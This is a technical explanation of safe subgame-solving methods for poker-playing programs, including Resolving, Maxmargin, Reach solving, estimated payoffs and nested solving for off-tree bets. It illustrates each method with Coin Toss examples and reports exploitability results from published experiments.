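Resolving guarantees only that the result is no worse than the blueprint. In Coin Toss with forfeiting allowed, the blueprint itself solves the gadget game, so Player 2 may keep forfeiting a quarter of the time. This happens because the gadget game lets the opponent terminate. Once no hand earns more by following than by terminating, the opponent can terminate every time, and nothing in the subgame then affects the result.

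Moravcik, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *Refining Subgames in Large Imperfect Information Games*, therefore measured the improvement and maximized it. Their subgame margin is the smallest drop in the opponent's value over all the hands it could bring:

$$\mathrm{margin}(\sigma,\sigma')=\min_{I}\left(\mathrm{CBV}^{\sigma}(I)-\mathrm{CBV}^{\sigma'}(I)\right).$$

A strategy with a margin of zero or more meets the condition of the safety theorem. Karel Ha presents resolving and Maxmargin together as linear programs in his master's thesis, *Solving Endgames in Large Imperfect-Information Games such as Poker* (2016). Both programs require the opponent's new value for each hand to be below the old one by at least the margin. Resolving accepts any solution with a margin of zero or more, while Maxmargin maximizes the margin.

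To solve large subgames with CFR, Moravcik and colleagues expressed this goal as a gadget game too. The opponent first chooses which hand to hold, and chance then deals the program a hand, weighted by the program's own range as before. They play the subgame, and the solver subtracts the chosen hand's old value from the opponent's payoff. If the program kept playing the blueprint, the opponent would earn exactly 0 with every hand. The opponent chooses the hand on which the program has improved least, so the program does best by making that smallest improvement as large as it can. The opponent has no option to terminate, so the program still gains by improving after it has matched the blueprint.

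The margins in Coin Toss are 0 − (1 − 2q) = 2q − 1 for a heads coin and 1/2 − (2q − 1) = 3/2 − 2q for a tails coin. Raising q increases the first and decreases the second, so the smaller margin is largest when they are equal. Both equal 1/4 at q = 5/8, so the Maxmargin strategy guesses Heads with probability 5/8.

| Player 2's strategy after Play | Value to Player 1 of playing heads | Value to Player 1 of playing tails | Smallest margin | Player 1's best average in the full game |
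|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 0 | +0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Heads 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Heads 5/8 (Maxmargin) | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Heads 3/4 | −0.50 | +0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Always Heads (unsafe) | −1 | +1 | −0.50 | 0.75 |
| Heads 1/4 (best possible) | +0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |

Maxmargin's 37.5 cents is better than the worst solution that Resolving allows. It is worse than the best one because the largest margin does not always give the lowest exploitability. Kubíček and colleagues prove that every Maxmargin solution also solves the Resolving gadget, so Maxmargin narrows the choice among safe strategies.

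In return, it guarantees an actual improvement if the opponent's best reply enters the subgame. If that reply enters with hand I, exploitability falls by at least the margin times the probability that chance and the program's own play lead to I. In Coin Toss, Player 1's best reply enters with a tails coin, which comes up half the time, so the guaranteed gain is 1/2 × 1/4 = 0.125. Exploitability actually falls by exactly that amount, from 0.50 to 0.375. If a best reply avoids the subgame, a better strategy there doesn't reduce exploitability.

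Ha also reports a test in no-limit hold'em, using the blueprint of an improved version of Nyx, a program that came second in one of the no-limit events of the 2014 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The team re-solved about 2,000 river subgames with each method, using 10,000 iterations of CFR+ and no card buckets. The average margin was 101.49 ± 7.09 mbb/h for Maxmargin, 8.79 ± 2.45 for Resolving and −518.5 ± 49.19 for unsafe solving (95% confidence intervals). Resolving therefore improved on the blueprint in practice, but by far less than was possible. The figure for unsafe solving covers only the hand that gains most in each subgame. An opponent cannot hold that hand every time, so the figure suggests that the full strategy may be much more exploitable but does not measure how much.

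### What the guarantees depend on

Burch and colleagues assume throughout that the game is two-player and zero-sum, with perfect recall (players never forget what they have seen or done). Different parts of the argument use different assumptions.

Step 4 of the proof works for any replacement strategy, however the program found it, as long as no opponent value rises. This step needs perfect recall, because the value of an information set must not depend on how the opponent played to reach it. It also needs the complete subgame, because otherwise the program would change its play in only part of an information set, whose parts it cannot tell apart. Burch and colleagues also consider which situations a player cannot tell apart when the other player is to act, so their subgames can be larger than the information sets of the player to move would suggest. In their 2026 work on test-time reasoning,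 Kubicek and colleagues note that methods that list only some of the situations need extra constraints to be safe.

Steps 1 to 3 rely on the game being zero-sum, because only then does an equilibrium strategy cap what the opponent can win. They also require that the program can play the blueprint inside the new subgame. A solver that drops a bet size the blueprint relies on may be unable to keep the opponent from exceeding the old values.

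The fixed payoffs must be exact as well. If the payoff for a tails coin were a dollar instead of 50 cents, the second condition would become 2q − 1 ≤ 1, and "always Heads" would again be a solution. If the fixed payoffs were so low that they added up to less than zero, no strategy could meet both limits, because the two values in Coin Toss always add up to zero.

Burch and colleagues bound how much exploitability can rise when the stored values come from an approximate equilibrium and the solver stops early. The increase is at most (N − 1)ε_S + ε_R, where N is the number of information sets the opponent may be in at the start of the subgame, ε_S is the most the opponent could improve on a stored value, and ε_R is the error left in the gadget game's solution. On the flop N is 1,176, so in the worst case ε_S is multiplied by 1,175, while ε_R is added only once.

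Brown and Sandholm give a bound for a program that replaces the blueprint's values with estimates of what the opponent would get against a better strategy. Let σ* be the least exploitable strategy that the program could reach by changing only its play in the subgames, and let Δ be the largest difference between an estimate and the opponent's true value against σ*. Maxmargin gives a strategy whose exploitability is at most that of σ* plus 2Δ. The theorem assumes a game without private actions, meaning moves that the other player cannot see. The bound is relative to σ* rather than the blueprint, so with poor estimates the result can be more exploitable than the blueprint.

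## How much better than the blueprint can the new strategy be?

Resolving and Maxmargin compare a new strategy only with the blueprint's play in the same subgame. In Coin Toss, Player 2 guesses a coin that Player 1 has chosen to play instead of sell. The blueprint left Player 1 50 cents, while the best possible strategy leaves nothing. Maxmargin left an average of 37.5 cents, and Resolving left between 25 and 50. In 2017, Brown and Sandholm closed much of this gap by changing the fixed payoffs that the opponent gets for staying out of the subgame. In January 2026, Kubíček and colleagues kept the payoffs and instead looked for the best of a gadget game's many solutions.

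### Giving back the opponent's mistakes

Under the Coin Toss blueprint, a heads coin is worth 50 cents to Player 1 if sold and nothing on average if played, so Player 1 makes a gift of 50 cents by playing it. Resolving and Maxmargin do not use this gift and keep the value of playing heads at 0 or less. Player 2 could instead let that value rise to 50 cents by guessing Tails more often, which lowers the value of playing a tails coin.

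Reach subgame solving adds the gift to the fixed payoff for that hand. This raises the payoff for heads from 0 to 0.50. The payoff for tails stays at 0.50 because playing was already Player 1's best choice with tails. If Player 2 guesses Heads with probability q, the margins are 0.50 − (1 − 2q) = 2q − 1/2 for heads and 0.50 − (2q − 1) = 3/2 − 2q for tails. Reach-Maxmargin maximizes the smaller margin, which is largest at q = 1/2, so it guesses each side half the time and leaves Player 1 with 25 cents.

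Adding the gift to Resolving gives Reach-Resolve, which widens the range of accepted q from [1/2, 3/4] to [1/4, 3/4]. The new range includes the perfect guess, 1/4, but still includes 3/4, which leaves Player 1 the full 50 cents.

In a longer game the opponent may have made several mistakes on the way to the subgame, and their gifts add up. For a hand I at the start of the subgame, the reach margin is

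$$M_r(I)=\mathrm{CBV}^{\sigma}(I)-\mathrm{CBV}^{\sigma'}(I)+\sum_{I'\cdot a'\sqsubseteq I}\lfloor g(I',a')\rfloor ,$$

where each I′ is an earlier decision of the opponent on the way to I, a′ is the action it took there, and g(I′, a′) is how much more its best action would have earned. The brackets mark a lower bound on the gift.

The program needs a lower bound because it would also have re-solved the subgames that the opponent declined to enter. Suppose that selling led to further play instead of a fixed price, and that re-solving this part of the game cut the value of selling heads from 50 cents to 25. The true gift would then be only 25 cents. Brown and Sandholm therefore count only alternatives that end the game at once, since re-solving cannot change their value:

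$$\lfloor g(I',a')\rfloor=\max_{a\in A_z(I')\cup\{a'\}}\mathrm{CBV}^{\sigma}(I',a)-\mathrm{CBV}^{\sigma}(I',a').$$

A_z(I′) is the set of actions that end the game immediately, such as a fold in poker. Crediting the whole 50 cents would still be safe, because Player 1 could get no more than it got against the blueprint. But if re-solving had made selling heads coins less profitable, Player 1 could then make up the difference by playing them instead.

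With the lower bound, exploitability is certain to fall if the opponent's best reply enters the subgame with a hand whose reach margin is positive. It falls by at least that margin times the probability that chance and the program's own play lead to the hand. In Coin Toss the best reply enters with tails, which has a margin of 50 cents and a probability of 1/2. The guaranteed drop is therefore 25 cents, which equals the actual drop from 50 cents to 25.

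In their paper on the poker program Libratus, Brown and Sandholm (2017) give the example of a seven and a two of different suits, the worst starting hand in hold'em. An opponent who plays this hand loses more than by folding it immediately. Earlier safe methods still protected against it in every subgame, which left less room to improve against the hands an opponent was likely to hold. Sandholm, in *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning*, describes the remedy as giving back what the opponent has lost through mistakes "while still being totally safe".

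### Why subgames have to share a gift

A program can count the same gift twice. To show how, Brown and Sandholm change Coin Toss so that a public coin flip after Play leads to one of two identical subgames. In both subgames, the blueprint guesses heads half the time and tails half the time, so playing a heads coin is again worth 0. Selling it is worth 50 cents, and Player 1's best average is 25 cents.

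If Player 2 re-solves only one of the subgames, it can safely always guess Tails there. With a heads coin, Player 1 wins a dollar in that subgame and nothing on average in the other, so playing is worth 50 cents, the same as selling. Playing a tails coin is worth −50 cents, also the same as selling. Player 1's best average is now 0.

But the program re-solves whichever subgame comes up, so in effect it re-solves both. If it always guesses Tails in both, Player 1 wins a dollar every time he plays a heads coin. He can then play heads, sell tails and average 25 cents, which erases the whole improvement.

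Brown and Sandholm require that the payoff increases, each weighted by the probability of reaching its subgame, total no more than the gift. Raising the heads payoff by 50 cents in both subgames satisfies this requirement, because 1/2 × 0.50 + 1/2 × 0.50 = 0.50. Reach-Maxmargin then guesses Heads with probability 3/8 in each subgame, which leaves Player 1 with 12.5 cents.

Hold'em has 1,755 strategically different flops, so a gift from the first betting round has to be divided among that many subgames. Many of them gain nothing from their share, while others could use far more.

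### Estimating what the opponent would get against better play

Gifts correct for the opponent's earlier play, but the payoffs still depend on how badly the blueprint plays inside the subgame. Brown and Sandholm also replaced those payoffs with estimates of what the opponent would get against σ*, the least exploitable strategy that the program could reach by changing only its play in the subgames. If the estimates are exact, safe solving gives a strategy no more exploitable than σ*, without needing σ* itself.

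In Coin Toss the exact values are the ones from which Resolving could rebuild the perfect guess, Heads with probability 1/4, and Maxmargin finds the same guess. (Brown and Sandholm's section on Reach solving has this guess reversed, as Heads 3/4, but their introduction to the game has it right.)

| Method | Payoff for heads | Payoff for tails | Probability of guessing Heads | Player 1's best average |
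|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolving | 0 | 0.50 | 1/2 to 3/4 | 0.25 to 0.50 |
| Maxmargin | 0 | 0.50 | 5/8 | 0.375 |
| Reach-Resolve | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1/4 to 3/4 | 0 to 0.50 |
| Reach-Maxmargin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| Either gadget with exact values | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1/4 | 0 |

(The table leaves out forfeiting, which plain Resolving also allows.)

Nobody knows the exact values in a large game, but a blueprint can estimate them well even if it plays badly. Brown and Sandholm solved a shortened version of hold'em that ends after the flop betting. With perfect play, one seat wins about 37 mbb/h. An abstraction 0.02% the size of the game produced strategies that a perfect opponent could beat by 112 mbb/h in one seat and 21 in the other, but its estimate of the game's value was 35 mbb/h. This is probably because both players in the abstraction have the same coarse view of the cards, so their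 mistakes partly cancel.

Resolving and Maxmargin let the opponent distinguish every card when replying to the blueprint, which overstates what the opponent could win against good play. For their estimates, Brown and Sandholm restrict the opponent's reply to the abstraction. They don't need a separate computation, because the opponent's strategy in the last iteration of CFR already approaches the best reply within the abstraction.

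The price is the guarantee against doing worse than the blueprint. What remains is the bound of 2Δ above σ*, where Δ is the largest error in any estimate. The errors count twice:

1. Against σ*, the opponent's value for any hand exceeds the estimate by at most Δ.
2. Maxmargin makes the largest such excess as small as possible, so its own excess is also at most Δ.
3. The estimate itself may be up to Δ above the opponent's true value against σ*.
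4. The opponent therefore gains at most 2Δ over that true value with any hand, and working back through its earlier decisions carries the same limit to the start of the game.

Suppose that in Coin Toss the estimate for heads is 20 cents too low and the estimate for tails is 20 cents too high. Maxmargin then guesses Heads with probability 0.35, and Player 1 can win 10 cents, well below the bound of 40. Brown and Sandholm also point out that a program can keep the original Resolving limits as extra constraints. This fully restores the guarantee but preserves only some of the gain from using estimates.

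### Allowing for errors in the estimates

A solver that treats estimates as exact can pass up a large gain to avoid a trivial loss. In Brown and Sandholm's example, the opponent may hold one of two hands, with estimated values of 1 and 10. One strategy limits the opponent to 0.99 with the first hand and 9.99 with the second, and another limits the opponent to 1.01 and 0. The methods above choose the first strategy because the second exceeds an estimate by 0.01. If the estimates could be off by about 1 in either direction, that 0.01 is negligible, while cutting a hand's value from 10 to 0 is a large improvement.

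Their remedy, distributional alternative payoffs, makes each fixed payoff random. The opponent sees the payoff it has drawn before deciding whether to enter the subgame, but the program does not see it. Suppose the two hands are equally likely and the opponent always chooses the better option. With fixed payoffs, the opponent averages 5.5 against the first strategy and 5.505 against the second, so the solver chooses the first. If each payoff instead follows a normal distribution around its estimate with a standard deviation of 1, the averages are about 5.89 and 5.70, so the solver chooses the second.

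The solver doesn't have to represent the infinitely many values that a random payoff can take. In each round of CFR, the opponent enters the subgame with probability P(X ≤ v), where X is the random payoff and v is the current value of entering. Brown and Sandholm prove that this gives the program the same strategy as solving the infinite game, though their experiments used a more complicated version that worked better. With a very narrow distribution, the method becomes Resolving. With a very wide one, the program maximizes the sum of the margins, regardless of which are negative.

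The right width depends on unknown errors. Brown and Sandholm set the standard deviation for each hand to the gap between the blueprint's estimate and the value of an unrestricted best response, which they present only as a rule of thumb that worked well.

### The 2017 exploitability tests

Brown and Sandholm tested all of these methods in shortened versions of no-limit hold'em, small enough to compute exploitability exactly. One version, which has a small and a large form, ends after the flop betting, and another ends after the turn betting. All allow only a few bet sizes. The blueprints sorted the hands of the last round into 200 to 30,000 buckets, although the flop alone has 1,286,792 distinct situations for every betting sequence. The program then re-solved each subgame as soon as the new public cards were dealt, treating every hand as distinct. The tests therefore measure how well re-solving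 corrects the errors caused by card buckets, but not how well it handles bets missing from the blueprint.

| Exploitability (mbb/h) | Small flop game, 200 buckets | Large flop game, 200 buckets | Large flop game, 30,000 buckets | Turn game, 20,000 buckets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 88.7 | 283.7 | 41.4 | 345.5 |
| Unsafe | 14.7 | 65.6 | 396.8 | 79.3 |
| Resolving | 60.2 | 179.6 | 23.1 | 251.8 |
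| Maxmargin | 30.1 | 134.7 | 19.5 | 234.4 |
| Reach-Maxmargin | 29.9 | 134.0 | 18.8 | 233.5 |
| Reach-Maxmargin, gifts not shared | 24.9 | 130.3 | 16.4 | 175.5 |
| Resolving with estimates | 11.7 | 52.6 | 30.1 | 76.4 |
| The same with distributional payoffs | 10.4 | 49.6 | 10.5 | 74.4 |
| The same with gifts | 10.2 | 49.3 | 9.8 | 72.6 |
| The same with gifts not shared | 9.6 | 49.1 | 8.8 | 70.7 |

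The estimates account for most of the improvement. In the small flop game, the best method that provably cannot do worse than the blueprint is still exploitable for 29.9 mbb/h, while the combined method, which lacks that guarantee, is exploitable for about 10. In the large flop game with 30,000 buckets, however, estimates alone did worse than plain Resolving (30.1 against 23.1), and exploitability fell to 10.5 only when Brown and Sandholm allowed for errors in the estimates.

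Gifts helped little when the subgames shared them correctly. In the rows marked "not shared", Brown and Sandholm multiplied the gifts by 1,755, as if each flop could use the whole gift. This weakens the guarantee, but it lowered exploitability in every test in the table. When they tried other multipliers in one flop game, a factor of about 1,000 worked best, and a factor of 100,000 made the strategy more exploitable than Maxmargin without gifts.

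Unsafe solving did better than all the guaranteed methods in three of the four columns. In the fourth, it raised exploitability from 41.4 to 396.8, which a designer could not have foreseen from the blueprint's own score. The combined method with correctly shared gifts beat unsafe solving in six of the nine settings that Brown and Sandholm tried. It lost narrowly in the large flop game with 2,000 buckets, and also lost in the small flop game with 2,000 and 30,000 buckets.

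For that last setting, all the figures differ by a factor of ten between the two versions of the paper. The blueprint's exploitability is 91.28 mbb/h in the conference version by Brown and Sandholm and 9.128 in the other. The lower figure fits better with the 88.7 and 37.4 reported for the blueprints with 200 and 2,000 buckets. The ranking of the methods is the same in both versions.

In the turn game, even the best method left an exploitability of 70.7 mbb/h. Re-solving from the turn does not change the strategy for the first two rounds, so any mistakes the blueprint makes there remain.

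### Choosing among a gadget game's solutions

The methods described so far change the payoffs of the gadget game. Kubíček and colleagues showed that the choice of equilibrium matters too. A gadget game typically has infinitely many equilibria, all with the same value inside the gadget game, but some are much more exploitable than others in the full game. In Coin Toss, for example, Resolving has solutions that cost Player 2 anywhere from 25 to 50 cents.

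These solutions all have the same value in the gadget game because the opponent terminates with some or all of its hands. How the program plays against a hand that never enters the subgame doesn't affect that value, so the program may play badly against it, even though the opponent may well reach the subgame with that hand in the full game.

Their refinement, gadget game sequential equilibrium, makes the opponent enter with every hand at least occasionally, by mistake. It is an equilibrium of the gadget game in which the opponent takes each action a at each opening choice s with a probability greater than

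$$\varepsilon\cdot\pi^{P}(s,a),\qquad \varepsilon\to 0^{+}.$$

The prior π^P is positive for every action and sets how likely each mistake is relative to the others. As ε shrinks to zero, the mistakes disappear, but the program's strategy remains a good reply to them. Most of the similar refinements that game theorists have used for decades require mistakes at every decision, which makes the computation numerically unstable. This one requires mistakes only at the opening choices that the gadget adds.

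Kubíček and colleagues prove that for every equilibrium of the gadget game, there is a refined one at least as good for the program against every hand the opponent could hold, so the program loses nothing by this restriction. Which refined equilibrium the solver finds depends on the prior, and they propose using the blueprint's range for the opponent. The solver then uses the same information as unsafe solving, but only to choose among safe strategies. Because the blueprint may give some hands zero probability of reaching the subgame, they set a minimum of 10⁻³ for each probability.

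The change to CFR is small. At the opponent's opening choices, the algorithm multiplies the strategy from regret matching by the matrix

$$B=(1-\varepsilon)\,I+\varepsilon P ,$$

in which I is the identity matrix and P comes from the prior, so that every option keeps a little probability. It multiplies the regrets by the transpose of B, and the rest of CFR stays the same. A linear program needs only an extra term in its objective.

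### The refinement in Coin Toss

In Coin Toss, Player 1's blueprint plays 3/4 of heads coins and 1/2 of tails coins. Under this prior, mistaken entries are more common with heads, so Player 2 does best against them by guessing Heads as often as it can. If Player 2 guessed Heads with probability above 3/4, Player 1 would gain by deliberately entering with tails. The refined solution therefore guesses Heads with probability 3/4, the most exploitable guess in the safe range. Player 1's best average is still 50 cents, the same as against the blueprint.

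Player 2's average result against an opponent who follows the blueprint still rises, from −6.25 to +12.5 cents a game. Unsafe solving would have earned 18.75 cents against that opponent, but would have let a perfect opponent win 75 cents.

A uniform prior, which weights heads and tails mistakes equally, rules out forfeiting but leaves every guessing probability q from 1/2 to 3/4 as a solution. A prior that favoured tails, the coins a perfect opponent would play, would select q = 1/2 and reduce Player 1's average to 25 cents. The refinement therefore works best when the prior resembles a strong opponent's range, and the Coin Toss blueprint is a poor guide to that range.

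### The 2026 experiments

Kubíček and colleagues used three games: Leduc hold'em, Liar's dice with one four-sided die per player, and a five-card version of Goofspiel, a game of secret bidding for prizes. For each game they took 25 blueprints from different stages of a CFR run and generated 20 more at random. They re-solved all the subgames at a chosen point in the game, with 5,000 iterations of CFR and ε = 10⁻³, and measured the exploitability of the combined strategy. They compared both gadgets with no prior, a uniform prior and the blueprint prior, and also ran unsafe solving.

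Adding a prior did not increase exploitability and often lowered it, in some cases by more than 50% compared with ordinary CFR. Resolving gained more from the prior than Maxmargin did. Unsafe solving did well with poor blueprints but worse as the blueprints improved. Resolving with the blueprint prior performed about as well as unsafe solving and kept its safety guarantee. The refined solutions took more iterations to converge, but stopping early gave results no worse than those without a prior.

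Kubíček and colleagues also played the methods against each other in larger versions of Goofspiel and Liar's dice, re-solving at every decision and estimating the value of later play. Unsafe solving did well in Goofspiel but poorly in Liar's dice, while Maxmargin did the opposite. Resolving with the blueprint prior did consistently well in both. All these games are tiny compared with Texas hold'em, and the researchers leave tests there to future work.

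In a follow-up from August 2026, Kubicek and colleagues replaced CFR with a learning algorithm that keeps every action's probability above zero, and found that Resolving improved weak blueprints more than the other methods. They attribute this partly to the same effect, since an opponent who always has some chance of entering the subgame leads the solver toward the stronger equilibria. Resolving made play slightly worse with the strongest blueprints in two of the three games, probably because of sampling noise and too little computing time.

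### Why Maxmargin is not always better than Resolving

Kubíček and colleagues give an example in which Maxmargin does worse than Resolving even with exact values. Researchers had long considered Maxmargin the better method, and every Maxmargin solution is also a Resolving solution. The developers of the poker program DeepStack found that Resolving did better in their early experiments, but the usual explanation was inaccurate value estimates.

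Chance picks one of three games, A, B or C, with equal probability. In each, the program and the opponent secretly choose Heads or Tails. The program wins 1 if the choices match and 0 otherwise, except that it wins 2 for matching on Heads in A and 3 for matching on Tails in B. The program cannot tell B from C, and the opponent cannot tell A from B. The program's best strategy is to choose Heads every time in A and a quarter of the time in B and C, which wins an average of 5/6.

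A blueprint that plays B and C perfectly but always chooses Tails in A earns only 1/6. (The paper swaps the blueprint's and the best strategy's choices in A, but the values it gives fit the version here.) The program only has to correct A, and Resolving allows this because no opponent value rises. Maxmargin maximizes the smallest improvement, which is the one in C. The program can improve C by at most 1/4, by choosing Heads half the time, and it must then do the same in B because it cannot tell the two apart. Even with the best choice in A, it then averages only 7/9, so Maxmargin rules out the perfect strategy.

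How much the program can improve on the blueprint against a given hand depends on how badly the blueprint happened to play against it, and is a poor guide to whether the opponent should enter the subgame with that hand. Kubíček and colleagues identify this bias in Maxmargin. In Leduc hold'em, Resolving with a prior beat Maxmargin in practice.

Neither gadget can improve some bad blueprints. In rock-paper-scissors with a blueprint that always plays rock, an opponent who has secretly chosen scissors loses 1. Always playing rock is the only strategy that holds scissors to −1, so both gadgets return the blueprint whatever the prior. Gifts would solve this problem. Paper wins 1 for the opponent, so choosing rock instead gives up 1 and choosing scissors gives up 2. Adding the full gifts to the opponent's payoffs raises all three to 1, and Reach-Maxmargin then plays each gesture a third of the time,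 which is the equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm's cautious lower bound would find no gift, because none of the opponent's choices ends the game. Kubíček and colleagues have not yet combined their refinement with gifts.

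## What does the program do when the opponent makes a move the blueprint leaves out?

The fixed payoffs in a gadget game come from the blueprint, so a program can look them up only for situations that the blueprint covers. In no-limit hold'em, an opponent can reach a situation outside the blueprint with a single bet. If the blueprint includes bets of 100 and 200 chips, treating a bet of 101 as 100 does little harm, but Brown and Sandholm expect the best reply to a bet of 150 to differ considerably from the replies to both 100 and 200. Adding bet sizes to the blueprint would narrow the gaps, but each one makes the game much larger.

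Until 2017, the leading programs used action translation, which treats the opponent's bet as one of the sizes in the blueprint and plays the stored reply to that size. Nested subgame solving instead computes a reply to the actual bet during play.

### Action translation

The simplest kind of translation always treats a bet as the nearest size in the blueprint. Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron showed how badly an opponent can exploit this in *Probabilistic State Translation in Extensive Games with Large Action Sets* (2009). Their programs could only fold, call, bet the pot or go all-in, and they measured nearness by ratio. If the pot holds 20 chips and each player has 990 left, the border between a pot-sized bet and an all-in bet is √(20 × 990), or about 141 chips, and the border between a check and a pot-sized bet is √20, or about 4.5. The program therefore replies to a bet of 5 chips exactly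 as it replies to a bet of 140. An opponent who knows this can bet 140 with strong hands and 5 with weak ones.

One test opponent never looked at its own cards. On the flop it made the largest bet that the program would treat as pot-sized, and on the turn the smallest bet that the program would treat as all-in. By then the pot was much larger than the one in the program's stored strategy, so the program folded too often and lost 13,500 mbb/h. Another opponent used the program's own strategy but changed the bet sizes. With the best quarter of its hands, it made the largest bet that the program would treat as the strategy's chosen size, and with the rest it made the smallest. Two copies of the same strategy break even, so its entire win of 2,710 mbb/h came from the bet sizes.

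Schnizlein and colleagues then had the program choose at random between the two nearest bet sizes in the blueprint, favoring the closer one. The card-blind opponent now lost 2,830 mbb/h, but the other opponent still won about 750 mbb/h, as much as it would win if the program folded every hand.

Ganzfried and Sandholm, in *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces*, proposed better probabilities in 2013. They called their rule the pseudo-harmonic mapping. Let x be the opponent's bet as a fraction of the pot, and let A and B be the nearest smaller and larger sizes in the blueprint. The program treats the bet as A with probability

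$$f(x)=\frac{(B-x)(1+A)}{(B-A)(1+x)}$$

and as B otherwise. Ganzfried (2015), in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em Competition*, gives the example of a 100-chip bet into a pot of 500, where the nearest options are a check (A = 0) and a quarter-pot bet (B = 0.25). With x = 0.2, the formula gives (0.05 × 1)/(0.25 × 1.2) = 1/6. The program treats the bet as a check one time in six and as a quarter-pot bet the other five.

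The formula gives the program the right calling rate in a simple model of bluffing. A bluff of x times the pot breaks even if the other player calls with probability 1/(1 + x), which is 5/6 for this bet. The program treats the bet as a check with probability 1/6, in which case it never folds. It treats the bet as a quarter-pot bet with probability 5/6, in which case it calls with probability 1/1.25 = 0.8. Its overall probability of continuing is therefore 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 0.8 = 5/6.

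The mapping was much less exploitable than earlier ones, and did about as well as they did against programs from the 2012 computer poker competition. But a correct calling rate does not correct the size of the pot, and the error carries over into the rest of the hand. Ganzfried describes two such hands played by Claudico, a program he helped build, in a 2015 match against professionals:

- Before the flop, Claudico folded an ace and a four of the same suit after putting in nearly half of its 20,000 chips. Translation had shrunk the opponent's raise, so the stored strategy was for a hand in which Claudico had put in about 7,000. A call would have been profitable with a 25% chance of winning, and Claudico had about 33% against the pair of nines that the opponent held.
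- In the other hand, the opponent raised on the flop by slightly less than the smallest raise in the blueprint. Translation had about a 3% chance of treating this as a call, and did so. Claudico later folded a strong hand on the turn with three-quarters of its chips already in the pot.

Doug Polk, one of the professionals, agreed that both folds would have been reasonable if the pot had been the size the stored strategy assumed. He regarded this mismatch as Claudico's biggest weakness, and the professionals could deliberately exploit it. Ganzfried called it the "off-tree problem" and argued that a better mapping would not remove it, because any blueprint small enough to compute has wide gaps between its bet sizes. Some programs made bets they would otherwise have avoided to bring the pot back to a size in the blueprint. Claudico solved the river during play with the true pot size, but this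 came too late to help in either hand.

### Solving for the actual bet

Brown and Sandholm's 2017 work extended subgame solving to these bets. In what they call the inexpensive method, the program solves only the part of the game that follows the new bet:

1. When the opponent makes a bet that the blueprint leaves out, the program sets up a subgame that starts just after it, with the true pot size and every pair of private hands.
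2. For each hand the opponent may hold, it looks up the value of the opponent's best alternative in the blueprint. This may be a check with one hand and a pot-sized bet with another.
3. It uses those values as the fixed payoffs in a gadget game such as Resolving or Maxmargin, and solves it.
4. It adds the solution to the blueprint, which now covers the new bet, and plays on. If the opponent makes another bet that is not in the enlarged blueprint, the program starts again from step 1.

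The payoffs in step 2 are meant to leave the opponent no reason to use the new bet. If a hand is worth 30 chips to the opponent after a bet of 100, it should be worth at most 30 if the opponent bets 101.

This method gives up the guarantee that the new strategy is no more exploitable than the one it replaces. That guarantee requires a complete strategy to compare against, including a reply to the 101-chip bet, which the blueprint lacks. Translation could supply a reply, but Brown and Sandholm rejected it because computing the opponent's best answer could take too long, and because translation is so exploitable that the resulting limits would be too loose to be useful. They instead used the opponent's value in the old abstraction as an estimate, so the quality of the new strategy depends on the error in that estimate. The estimate is too low if the missing bet is better for some hand than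 every action in the blueprint. In general, they found that the blueprint needs only a few near-optimal actions for the estimates to be close.

Unsafe solving cannot use the inexpensive method because it needs the opponent's range after the bet. Bayes' rule would calculate that range from how often the blueprint makes the bet with each hand, but the blueprint never makes it, so the range is undefined. Safe methods don't have this problem because the gadget lets the opponent choose which hands enter the subgame.

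For unsafe solving, the program therefore has to go back to the opponent's decision before the bet, add the bet to the options there and solve everything that follows. The solution shows how often each hand should make the new bet, which gives the missing range. Brown and Sandholm call this the expensive method because the program also has to solve for the options the opponent did not take. If the blueprint has a check and four bet sizes at that point, the solver works through six branches and uses one. If the missing bet is the first action of the hand, the program has to re-solve the entire game. Safe methods can also work this way, but they do not need to.

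### Repeating the solve as the hand goes on

As the hand goes on, fewer situations remain possible, so each new solve can use a finer model. On the turn, each player can hold only 1,128 different pairs of private cards, so the solver can treat each pair separately instead of using buckets.

Libratus solved a subgame when play reached the turn and another after each later bet by the opponent. The first solve was unsafe, because that required less stored information, and the later ones were safe. Before the turn, Libratus mostly followed its blueprint and still used translation, because the blueprint already covered those rounds in detail, with many bet sizes. Solving so much of the game during play would also have required a coarser model.

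The new subgames still included only some of the possible bet sizes. *Fast Payoff Matrix Sparsification Techniques for Structured Extensive-Form Games* (2021) lists the sizes Libratus used on the river. For the first bet, Libratus could choose among six sizes from a quarter of the pot to eight times the pot, or go all-in. The subgame allowed the opponent a first bet of 0.35, 0.65 or 1 times the pot, or all-in. The opponent's list can be shorter because the program solves again if the opponent bets another amount. Libratus also raised or lowered all of its own sizes by a random 0 to 8% when it began solving in a hand, so that opponents had to keep adjusting to new bets.

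Each new solve has to start from the strategy the program is now playing, which may differ from the blueprint. The program therefore needs to carry over its own range and the opponent's value for each hand from the last solution.

Suppose the program checks half the time and bets half the time in the blueprint. A certain opponent hand is worth nothing after the check and 2 chips after the bet, an average of 1 chip. The first solve returns a strategy that always bets but then plays so that the hand is worth only 1 chip, which respects the limit. If the next solve used the blueprint's value of 2 chips as its limit, it could return a strategy that lets the hand win 2. The opponent would then win 1 chip more on average with this hand than against the blueprint, even though each solve had met its own limit.

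DeepStack, which uses a similar method called continual re-solving, also carries forward its own range and the opponent's values, and Moravčík and colleagues give the rules for updating them. After its own action, the program updates its range by Bayes' rule and takes the opponent's values for that action from the last solution. After a new card, it takes the opponent's values computed for that card. After the opponent's action, it changes nothing, so the payoffs for the next solve are the opponent's values from before the bet, much as in the inexpensive method. The update never uses the size of the opponent's bet, so DeepStack needs no translation.

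### The 2017 test with a missing bet

Brown and Sandholm compared translation with nested solving in a version of hold'em that ends after the flop betting. Players could bet half, three-quarters or all of the pot, at most once before the flop and at most three times on the flop. The blueprint of the player under test left out the three-quarter bet, but the opponent could use it. With nested solving, each time the opponent bet three-quarters of the pot, the player solved the rest of the game, again without that size, and followed the solution until the opponent made the same bet again. All cards remained distinct, so card buckets did not affect the result.

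| How the player handled the missing bet | Method | Exploitability (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-harmonic translation | – | 1,465 |
| Resolving | Inexpensive | 150.2 |
| Reach-Maxmargin | Expensive | 149.2 |
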